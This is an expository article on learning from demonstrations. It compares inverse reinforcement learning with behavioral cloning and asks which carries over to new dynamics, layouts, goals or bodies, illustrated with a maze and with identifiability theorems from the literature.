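# Inferring rewards or copying policies: which carries over when the environment changes

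## Two ways to learn from demonstrations, and what can change afterwards

Learning from demonstrations means teaching a machine a task by showing it the task done well, instead of programming every step or writing down a score for it to maximize. The demonstrator may be a person with a joystick or another program. The machine can copy the demonstrator's choices, or it can work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve and find its own way to do so. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two primary approaches. Both can produce the same behavior as long as nothing changes, but their results diverge when the machine has to cope with a different floor, building, goal or body.

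Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" for both approaches, as does *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), while other writing uses the term only for copying. Here "direct imitation", or "copying" for short, means learning a rule of behavior from demonstrations without keeping a reward that a machine could optimize again.

### The maze

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, and a small maze can show its parts. A robot starts at a fork where one corridor reaches the goal in four moves and the other in six.

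A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the cell the robot occupies. An *action* is a move north, south, east or west. The *dynamics*, written $T(s' \mid s,a)$, give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On a dry floor, "east" moves the robot one cell east unless a wall blocks it. On a slick floor, the wheels might spin and leave it in place half the time. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a score for each step. In this maze, every move scores −1 until the robot reaches the goal, where the run ends.

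A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives a probability for each action in every state. Its *value* from a starting state is the total reward it earns on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a point lost ten moves from now counts as about a third of a point. Runs through the maze are short, so $\gamma$ can be 1. The value is then minus the expected number of moves, which is −4 for the short corridor and −6 for the long one. Reinforcement learning searches for a high-value policy by trial and error, without knowing $T$ or $R$ in advance.

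### Copying the choices

*Behavioral cloning* is the simplest direct imitation. It breaks the demonstrations into pairs, each holding a state and the action the demonstrator took there, and fits a policy with parameters $\theta$ that makes those actions as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)$$

This is maximum likelihood, the same supervised learning used to fit an image classifier to its labels. Suppose a somewhat careless demonstrator runs the maze 100 times and takes the short corridor 88 times. The best-fitting policy then takes the short corridor with probability 0.88. The calculation uses neither the reward nor the dynamics.

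Cloning can fail even when the environment stays the same. A small error puts the robot in a state that few demonstrations cover, its next choice is worse, and the errors accumulate, a problem known as covariate shift. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) tested cloning on nine simulated control tasks. It did very well on a reaching task but never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance on a humanoid body. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, in which the learner acts and the demonstrator then shows what to do in the states the learner reached. So a clone's failure in the demonstrator's own maze is not, by itself, evidence about how well copying works in a new one.

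### Inferring the reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from observed behavior, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behavior. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define the input to IRL as observed behavior and a decision process with the reward missing. The output is the reward function that best explains the behavior.

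"Best explains" needs some model of how demonstrators turn rewards into choices. A model of perfect demonstrators won't do: the 12 wrong turns would rule out every reward that favors the short corridor. The usual choice comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a whole path $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward $R(\tau)$:

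$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths would match the demonstrator's average behavior, and this one has the highest entropy, meaning it builds in no further preferences. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this formula.

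There is also an action-by-action version, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\,Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{\,Q(s,a')}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward of the action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but bad ones remain possible. If the fork is the only real choice in the maze, $Q$ there is −4 for the short corridor and −6 for the long one. Under the model, the short corridor is therefore $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the long one, and is taken in about 88 runs out of 100. Inferring the reward reverses this calculation. Given 88 short runs and 12 long ones, and assuming that all moves carry the same penalty, the penalty per move is $\ln(88/12)/2$, or about one point.

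In larger problems, the designer picks features of a path, such as the number of moves or left turns, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. The weights are then learned in a loop. Each pass computes the policy implied by the current weights, compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations, and raises the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer show that each pass increases the likelihood of the demonstrations. This kind of IRL is therefore also maximum likelihood estimation, but the parameters define a reward, and the policy is derived from that reward.

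The two versions of the model behave differently when outcomes depend on chance. If the short corridor is slick, so that each move along it fails half the time, it takes eight moves on average, against six for the long one. Ziebart and colleagues handled chance approximately, by multiplying $e^{R(\tau)}$ by the probability of the outcomes along the path. In the slick maze, this gives too much weight to lucky runs, and the model demonstrator picks the slick corridor about 51 times in 100, compared with 12 in the action-by-action version. Gleave and Toyer describe the first pattern as risk-seeking, and using this approximation to fit a reward to cautious people's behavior will distort the reward.

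So far, inferring the reward has given no advantage over cloning. Cloning gave 0.88, and putting the inferred reward back through the demonstrator model gives 0.88 again. Ho and Ermon proved a general version of this result. With full knowledge of the demonstrator's behavior and no restriction on the reward, IRL followed by reinforcement learning in the same environment yields a policy that visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator did. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from other conditions, such as scarce data or a change of environment.

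The inferred reward is also not unique. A two-point penalty for entering the long corridor, with no other penalties, explains the 88 and the 12 just as well as a one-point penalty per move. Some such ambiguities are harmless in the environment where the demonstrations took place. For example, potential shaping changes the reward but not the best policy under the original dynamics.

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) produces only a policy worth keeping, though it can resemble IRL because it trains with a learned score. A classifier learns to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and its output serves as the reward during training. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the demonstrator, because it can no longer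 tell their pairs apart.

### What can change

After learning, the cloned policy and the inferred reward stay fixed while the situation changes. *Re-optimization* means training or planning a new policy for the inferred reward in the new situation.

| Change | What stays the same | What a frozen policy would need | What a re-optimized reward would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dynamics (a slick floor) | Cells, available moves, goal | Old choices that happen to remain good | A model of the new floor, or practice on it |
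| New layout or appearance (a moved wall, fresh paint) | The goal and the cost of moving | Sensible choices in cells or camera images that no demonstration covered | A new plan, and a score that still registers the goal |
| New task (another goal) | Floor, walls, body | The goal as an input, or new demonstrations | The new goal, from some other source |
| New body (legs for wheels) | The maze and the goal | A translation from old commands to new ones | A reward on places instead of motor commands, and practice with the new body |

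If the short corridor instead becomes slick after the demonstrations, the frozen policy still enters it 88 times in 100 and needs 7.76 moves on average. Re-optimizing "one point per move" sends the robot down the long corridor every time, which takes six moves. The gap of 1.76 is the frozen policy's *suboptimality*, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy in the same environment. But re-optimizing the two-point toll, which explained the demonstrations equally well, sends the robot down the slick corridor every time. That takes eight moves, which is worse than the frozen policy's average.

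Re-optimizing the reward requires a model of the slick floor or time to practice on it, and the frozen policy is given neither. When an experiment finds that re-optimizing worked better, part of the advantage may come from the practice.

A new wall across the short corridor is also a change of dynamics, since a move that worked in one cell now fails. It gets its own row because layout changes often lead to states that no demonstration covered, and because the frozen policy can fail completely. In 88 of 100 runs, the robot following that policy moves up to the wall and keeps pushing against it. With a penalty of one point per move, re-optimization finds the long corridor. Under the toll, the robot would stay at the wall permanently, since waiting there incurs no penalty.

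New paint changes only the camera images, while the cells, moves and goal stay the same. A policy that maps images to moves can then fail, but so can a reward that scores images. If images of the goal no longer score highly, more optimization won't fix the reward.

When the goal moves, neither the policy nor the reward contains the new location, but the part of the reward that does not depend on the destination may still carry over. Ziebart and colleagues used this idea in their study of taxi drivers. They collected GPS traces covering over 100,000 miles from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh and modeled the road network as a decision process with more than 300,000 states. Each trip had its own destination, but they assumed that drivers weigh road types, speeds, lanes and turns the same way wherever they are going, so one set of weights could serve every trip. On 7,403 held-out trips, given the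 start and the destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's real route, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. This is decent evidence that one reward can serve many destinations on the same roads. The study does not settle whether a copied policy would have done worse, because the other models in the comparison were also IRL methods.

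A cloned policy can take the desired goal as an extra input, $\pi(a \mid s, \text{goal})$, so that one policy covers many destinations without using a reward. Gammelli and colleagues describe this approach and expect it to do better on unseen goals than plain cloning.

A new body usually changes the available actions and the dynamics, and sometimes the states. A policy cloned from a wheeled robot outputs wheel speeds, which a legged robot can't use. Even when the commands match, as Gammelli and colleagues note, the demonstrator's best policy may not be the learner's best if their bodies or capabilities differ. A robot too wide for the short corridor should take the long one, no matter how often the demonstrator took the short one. The learner can avoid part of the problem by copying the demonstrator's sequence of positions and finding its own commands, an approach that Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis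 call implicit imitation. Rewards can also fail to transfer. "One point per move" makes sense for both wheels and legs, but a reward fitted to the wheel motors' torques can't be computed for a robot that walks.

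## The argument that rewards transfer better than policies

In the slick maze, a penalty of one point per move sent the robot down the long corridor, while the cloned policy kept entering the short one. Stuart Russell made the general argument in 1998, when he introduced IRL. As Arora and Doshi report, even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier action outcomes, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. The same change does not alter the reward. If the new environment has extra states, the learner may only need to extend the reward to cover them.

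Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their paper is also the source of the best-known version of the claim, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A key issue they identified is that many rewards fit the same behavior. For instance, every policy is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere.

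### What Abbeel and Ng proved

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the claim that rewards transfer better than policies. They described it as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning and concluded that it was natural to learn the reward from demonstrations.

One of their test environments shows how a reward can be more "succinct" than a policy. It is a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square blocks, and the reward depends only on the block. A policy has to specify an action for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward needs only 64 weights, about nine in ten of which are zero.

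Their proof, however, does not rely on finding the right reward. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The value of a policy is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy $\tilde{\pi}$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. For any weights $w$ whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

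$$\left| w \cdot \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - w \cdot \mu_E \right| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \mu(\tilde{\pi}) - \mu_E \rVert_2 \;\le\; \epsilon$$

A policy whose feature expectations closely match the demonstrator's does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every candidate set of reward weights, including the true one, so the learner doesn't need to know which weights are true. To find such a policy, the algorithm picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is at most $\epsilon$. Some mixture of the policies it has found then matches the demonstrator's feature expectations closely enough. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the true reward.

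This guarantee covers imitation in one environment. Feature expectations depend on the dynamics, so matching them on a dry floor does not guarantee a match on a slick one. Matching the demonstrator in the dry maze also does not determine whether to use "one point per move" or the two-point toll on the next floor.

Their experiments have the same limit, because they always tested the learner where the demonstrator had acted and so are not evidence about transfer. On the grid, where each action failed 30% of the time, IRL approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three copying methods needed. But these methods were weak baselines. One copied the expert's action in cells it had seen and moved at random elsewhere, while the other two used a single distribution over actions for each block, which could not express the expert's policy. In a driving simulator, two minutes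 of demonstration were enough to reproduce each of five driving styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. These results are good evidence that inferring a reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

### Four premises

To get from "the reward defines the task" to "an inferred reward will work in a new place", the argument needs four premises.

1. The task is the same reward in both places. This is false if what people want depends on the setting. A courier who cares only about speed in a warehouse also cares about noise in a hospital at night.
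2. Demonstrations reveal that reward. This is false if several rewards fit the behavior, which can happen even when the learner has a perfect model of the demonstrator, or if the learner takes the demonstrator's mistakes for preferences.
3. The learner can re-optimize in the new place. This is false if it has neither a model of the new dynamics nor a safe way to practice. A helicopter that starts by exploring at random will almost certainly crash on its first trial, as The Gradient points out.
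4. Optimizing does not exploit errors in the estimate. This is false if the search for a high score leads to situations that the inferred reward overrates, as when the toll leaves the robot waiting at the wall forever.

Russell's point about noisier actions concerns the demonstrator's actual reward. That reward transfers if the task stays the same and the learner can re-optimize, but an inferred reward transfers only if all four premises hold.

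### A policy with more inputs

People who favor copying can reply that this comparison is unfair. The cloned policy fails in the slick maze because its only input is the robot's cell. Suppose it also receives the slip rate of the short corridor, and the demonstrator runs the maze on both floors. Under the action-by-action model, she takes the short corridor only 12 times in 100 when it is slick, and the clone learns how she acts on each floor. On the slick floor it now averages 6.24 moves without planning or practice, against 7.76 for the old clone and 6 for the policy re-optimized for the reward.

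The reply is even stronger in the extreme case of a policy that takes a full description of the environment as input and outputs what the demonstrator would do there. Such a policy already encodes the task, so a separate reward adds nothing if the aim is to act as the demonstrator would. Re-optimizing a reward is also a rule that maps a description of an environment to actions. The practical difference is whether the learner gets such a rule from demonstrations in many environments or from one reward and a planner.

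The reply's weakness is that the clone's inputs must include whatever changes, and the demonstrations must vary it. A clone trained on slip rates of 0 and 50% must estimate the rate at which the long corridor becomes the better choice, whereas a planner with the right reward can calculate that it is one third. If somebody locks a door and no demonstration included a locked door, the clone has little basis for choosing an action.

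Demonstrations from varied environments also help IRL. A demonstrator who cared only about the toll would take the short corridor just as often after it became slick, so her switch to the long one rules out the toll as her only concern. An experiment would therefore be a poor test of which method carries over better if it gave a conditioned policy demonstrations from many environments but gave IRL demonstrations from only one.

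### One act, several explanations

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator is noisy but otherwise sensible. Real people also have false beliefs, put things off and misjudge risks. To infer their reward, a learner has to separate what they want from how they try to get it.

Suppose a different demonstrator runs the dry maze 100 times and takes the *long* corridor in 88 of them. If the fork is the only real choice, each row below explains her behavior equally well.

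| Explanation | Reward | How she decides | Best route on the dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the long corridor | −1 per move, +4 for the long corridor | Better options are more likely | Long |
| She is wrong about the floor | −1 per move | Better options are more likely, but she believes that moves along the short corridor fail half the time | Short |
| She enjoys walking | +1 per move | Better options are more likely | Long |
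| She chooses perversely | −1 per move | Worse options are more likely | Short |
| She wants nothing | 0 everywhere | She takes the long corridor 88 times in 100, whatever the reward | Either |

In the first row, the long corridor is worth −6 + 4 = −2 points and the short one −4. In the second row, she expects −6 from the long corridor and −8 from the short one. The gap is two points in both rows, as it was for the first demonstrator, so the split is again 88 to 12.

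If she likes the long corridor but the robot treats her choice as a mistake, the robot loses two points on every run. It also loses two points if she chose the corridor by mistake but the robot infers that she likes it. A clone of her behavior loses 0.24 points in the first case and 1.76 in the second, so in both cases copying does better than inferring the wrong explanation but worse than inferring the right one.

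More observation could help decide between some of these explanations. If someone shows her that the short corridor is dry and she switches to it, a false belief that it was wet becomes a much better explanation than a liking for walking. But watching her in more mazes can't distinguish "enjoys walking" from "chooses perversely". The second explanation reverses the sign of the reward and also has her minimize it instead of maximizing it, so both explanations predict the same choices in every maze.

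Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the general version in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward and $p$ is a *planner* that turns rewards into policies and includes her biases. A pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward fits $\pi$ with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. They assume the learner knows the policy perfectly, so more data cannot help. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the learner does, some possible reward makes its loss at least half of the largest loss any policy could incur.

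Preferring the simplest pair does not rule out useless pairs, because they are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a fitting pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no fitting pair can have a much shorter program than the policy alone. But a few extra lines turn the policy's shortest program into one that outputs a useless pair, such as the indifferent planner with a reward of zero. Reversing both signs also takes little code, so $(-p, -R)$ is about as simple as $(p, R)$.

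Another of their useless pairs of planner and reward bears directly on transfer. The reward gives one point for doing what the person did in that state and nothing for any other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Re-optimizing this reward returns the person's old action in every state, however the dynamics change. The reward is just a copy of the policy in another form, so inferring a reward does not guarantee something more portable than a policy.

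Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the useless ones. It would have to record, for example, how far irrelevant numbers shift the price people will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Their measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the right pair is the shortest. The result about reversed signs does not depend on this conjecture, and it is serious on its own because a robot that optimized the reverse of someone's reward would do the worst thing available.

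People still work out what others want every day, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and conclude that a machine needs some of these *normative assumptions* too. Ordinary IRL already assumes that demonstrators are more likely to take better actions, which excludes the perverse demonstrator. The theorem doesn't count against IRL with such an assumption, but the inferred reward is reliable only if the assumption is close enough to the truth.

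### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

Christiano's table is the fully conditioned policy from the copying side's reply. A machine with that table can do what the person would do in any new environment, so it doesn't need a reward. The reward matters when the machine should do *better* than the person, because the machine must then know which parts of her behavior to discard. Christiano writes that the model of her errors is then "the main affair". Modeling her behavior more accurately won't provide that error model, since a perfectly accurate model would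 only let the machine mimic her. He thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) discuss how a learner's model of a person can be wrong about what she can do, what she knows and what she is planning. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Or suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal but gets two days wrong scores lower, so a learner that selects for accuracy would choose the wrong reward.

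They also ran the inference for Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. A standard model assumes she is rational apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, this model assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she did it on the final day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because under this model only noise could explain the whole sequence. A second model allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give immediate costs and benefits too much weight, and it never assigned a high probability to her not caring about the task.

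Suppose the deadline moves to day five. A machine that copied what Alice did on each calendar day would still be waiting when the deadline passed. A machine optimizing the reward that the standard model infers after six days would skip the task. The discounting model leaves open that Alice wants the task done, and if she does, a machine optimizing for her would start on day one. In this example, inferring a reward helps only if the model accounts properly for her procrastination.

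How wrong can the model be before the reward becomes useless? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define the question precisely. The learner assumes that a rule $f$ turns rewards into behavior, while the demonstrator really follows a rule $g$. Given enough data, the learner settles on a reward $R_h$ that explains what it sees:

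$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

For $f$ to count as robust to $g$, every such $R_h$ must at least lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true reward $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Plain numerical distance is unsuitable because doubling a reward moves it a long way without changing any ranking, and two tiny rewards can be close together but rank everything in opposite order. With their measure, they find that very mild errors in the behavioral model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

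The maze shows how this can happen. Suppose that moves along the short corridor fail 30% of the time, and the demonstrator knows it. She expects the short corridor to take 5.7 moves and the other route to take six, so with a penalty of one point per move she takes the short corridor 57 times in 100. The learner slightly overestimates the failure rate, at 36%, and assumes that she uses the same figure. It calculates 6.25 moves for the short corridor, which would mean that she tends to take the slower route. It therefore infers that she gains about 1.1 points per move, when she actually loses one.

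The corridors in this example are nearly tied, which is where a small error does the most damage. Skalse and Abate's definition is also demanding, since the learner has to come close for every reward that the demonstrator might have. Their result therefore shows that a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, but typical errors could be much smaller. In a longer study, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add that the accuracy of the reward matters less when IRL is used only for imitation, because a false reward is acceptable as long as it produces the right behavior. But the same reward may produce the wrong behavior when it is re-optimized in a new environment.

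### Learning the errors, and learning from them

If assumptions about human error are risky, a learner might infer the errors from data along with the rewards. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated demonstrators in small grid environments. Some demonstrators discounted future rewards hyperbolically, some over- or underestimated the risk of slipping, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The learner represented the demonstrator's planner as a neural network and adjusted the network to fit the demonstrator's behavior.

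Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that a learner cannot infer both a demonstrator's planner and her reward from her behavior without making assumptions. Shah and colleagues explicitly assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar environments. Her behavior could still fit either maximizing a reward or minimizing its negative, so they added one of two assumptions: either she is close to optimal, or the learner knows her reward on some of the tasks. In the second case, the learner first fits the planner on those tasks, then uses it to infer her reward on the others.

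Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned poorly compared with an exact algorithm, and this lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. The loss from imprecise planning is an engineering problem that better networks could reduce, but learners would still need those assumptions.

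A demonstrator's bias can even help a learner infer her reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a person near a hole who can pursue either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move doesn't show which one she values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one, so a learner that knows about her optimism can infer her preference from a single move. A learner that assumed she was rational might conclude that she doesn't mind falling in. Skalse and Abate report that in Chan, Critch and Dragan's experiments, wrong models of the demonstrator could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

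## What theory proves about transferring an inferred reward

In the maze, a penalty for each move and a penalty for using the long corridor fitted the demonstrations equally well, but only the per-move penalty still worked on the slick floor. Theorists have worked out which rewards a learner can never tell apart, however many demonstrations it sees, and when the difference matters in a new environment. Their results are fairly exact but apply to small, idealized environments.

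### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell gave the basic theorem in 1999. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$\hat{R}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters to the reward, and the next step subtracts the same amount. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which no policy can change because it depends only on the starting state. Designers sometimes shape rewards on purpose because rewarding progress can speed up learning.

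The cancellation works under any dynamics. Skalse and Abate accordingly prove that two rewards that differ only by shaping rank all policies in the same order in every environment, as long as the discount factor stays the same. Shaping only breaks transfer because of how learners store it. Many IRL methods keep one score for each state and action, with no place for the next state. If each action has a certain outcome $T(s,a)$, the stored score is

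$$\hat{R}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$$

and the old dynamics are now part of the reward.

Take a building with a start S, a room L to the left and a room R to the right, and a discount factor of 0.9. During training, "up" from L reaches the goal, which pays one point, and R is a dead end. The best achievable values are therefore $V(L)=1$, $V(S)=0.9$ and $V(R)=0$. Using these values as potentials gives the following scores:

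| State and action | True reward in training | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, left | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 |
| S, right | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |
| L, up | 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| R, up | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

The stored reward is the *advantage* of each action, which is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. It explains the demonstrations perfectly. If someone rebuilds the wall so that the goal opens from R instead of L, going right is worth 0.9 points and going left is worth nothing. But an agent that optimizes the stored reward still scores left as 0 and right as −0.9, so it goes left and never reaches the goal.

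If the agent had kept the potentials and applied them to the states it actually entered, it would have chosen to go right. Going right would score −0.9 and then a discounted 0.9, for a total of 0. Going left would score 0 at first, but the agent would then be stuck in L and lose 0.1 points on every further step, which adds up to −0.9 after discounting. Both totals are 0.9 lower than the true ones, so their order is correct.

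The stored reward is the old policy in another form. Under the action-by-action model of the demonstrator, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, so the advantage $Q - V$ is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose a learner optimizes $\log \pi$ as its reward in another environment, using the same model. If every future state is worth zero, then the present state is worth $\log \sum_a e^{\log \pi(a \mid s)} = \log 1 = 0$, so zero is a consistent value everywhere, and the resulting policy is $e^{\log \pi} = \pi$. The new environment's dynamics do not affect this result. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for doing whatever the person did had the same defect. They built theirs as a warning, but an ordinary IRL algorithm can arrive at $\log \pi$ by fitting the data well.

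### Rewards that score only states

One remedy is to infer a reward that doesn't depend on the action. A theorem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* supports this. Suppose the true reward depends only on the state, and the learner finds a state-only reward that explains the demonstrator's policy. If the training environment meets a condition called *decomposability*, the two rewards differ only by a constant, and the inferred one gives the right policy under all dynamics.

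Decomposability requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if the demonstrator could reach either of them in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

In the maze, "one point per move" and the toll can both be written as scores on cells, so a state-only rule allows both. The fork was the only real choice, so most cells were not linked. If the demonstrator could also have waited in any cell, every cell would have been linked to its neighbors, and her behavior would have revealed the toll, because someone who cares only about the toll has no reason to keep walking once she is in the short corridor.

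The proof works when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. With random outcomes, decomposability is not enough to identify the reward. Suppose every action draws the next state from the same probability distribution over all states. All states are then linked, so the dynamics are decomposable, but the demonstrator's choices don't affect where she goes. Every state-only reward therefore fits her behavior, including the true one with its sign reversed.

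A second theorem in the same paper gives a converse. If the true reward is state-only, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must be state-only too. The counterexample in its proof resembles the building, except that the agent returns to the start after each room and can loop forever. When two actions swap their destinations, an agent with the stored reward collects a true reward of −1 on every lap. This rules out rewards that depend on the action. The theorem as stated also rules out rewards that depend on the next state, which is too strong, because shaping applied to the actual next state doesn't change the right policy.

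The algorithm learns two functions, a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $h(s)$, and fits the combination $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the demonstrations. If transitions are deterministic, the environment is decomposable, and the true reward depends only on the state, then $g$ converges to the true reward and $h$ to the value function, each up to a constant. The learner can then keep $g$ and discard $h$, which contains everything specific to the training environment.

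The main drawback of state-only rewards is that some real preferences are about actions. A state-only reward can encode that a robot should reach the shelf, but not that it should use little electricity or avoid jerking its arm, unless the designer adds energy used or recent movement to the state.

### Demonstrations in two environments

The other main remedy is to watch the same demonstrator in a second environment. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) reviews earlier results for a learner that knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly. If the demonstrator follows the action-by-action model, her policy in one environment determines $R(s,a)$ up to potential shaping. With 100 states and five actions, the reward has 500 values, and the policy leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one potential per state.

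One of these is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score changes no ranking as long as runs never end early. The other 99 matter, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in earlier work that a reward transfers exactly to all dynamics only if it is known up to a constant.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations under different dynamics can remove this ambiguity. An error in the reward goes unnoticed in both environments only if it is a shaping term in both. In the rebuilt building, for example, the demonstrator goes right, and the stored advantage can't explain that. Rolland and colleagues gave an exact test in 2022, the *rank condition*:

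$$\operatorname{rank}\left[\,E - \gamma T_1 \;\; E - \gamma T_2\,\right] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The matrix $E$ copies each state's potential to all of its actions, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ average the next state's potential under the dynamics of the first and second environments. Each half of the combined matrix therefore generates all the shaping terms that cannot be detected in one environment. Both halves always generate the constants. The condition holds when the constants are all they share, and two environments are then enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

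This solution assumes that the policy is known perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how it can fail when the policy is estimated, using an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The demonstrator gets one point whenever she is in state 1.

- In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever she does.
- In the second, it is 0 with probability 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises this by a small amount $\beta$.

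Suppose the learner infers the true reward with its sign reversed. In the first environment, actions have no effect, so the expert chooses at random and the reversed reward fits her behavior perfectly. In the second, she has only a slight reason to avoid one action in one state, and the reversed reward fits with an error that shrinks as $\beta$ does. The rank condition still holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

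The mistake shows up in a third environment, where state 0 always leads to state 1 and the agent can choose to stay in state 1 or leave. The demonstrator would want to stay, but an agent with the reversed reward prefers to leave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that this agent loses about 4.81, measured by the demonstrator's reward. With unlimited data, the learner would have noticed the tiny preference in the second environment and avoided the error, but with ordinary amounts of data it couldn't distinguish that preference from noise.

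### How different the two environments have to be

The rank condition depends only on whether the two environments differ in the right way, so even nearly identical environments can satisfy it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how much the environments differ.

Each reward can be treated as a point in a space. The rewards that explain the demonstrations in one environment form a flat sheet through the true reward, and those that explain the demonstrations in the other form a second sheet. Both sheets contain the line of rewards that differ from the true one by a constant, all of which are safe to use. If the sheets cross at a wide angle, any reward close to both must be close to this line. If they are nearly parallel, a reward can be close to both sheets but far from the line, as the reversed reward was.

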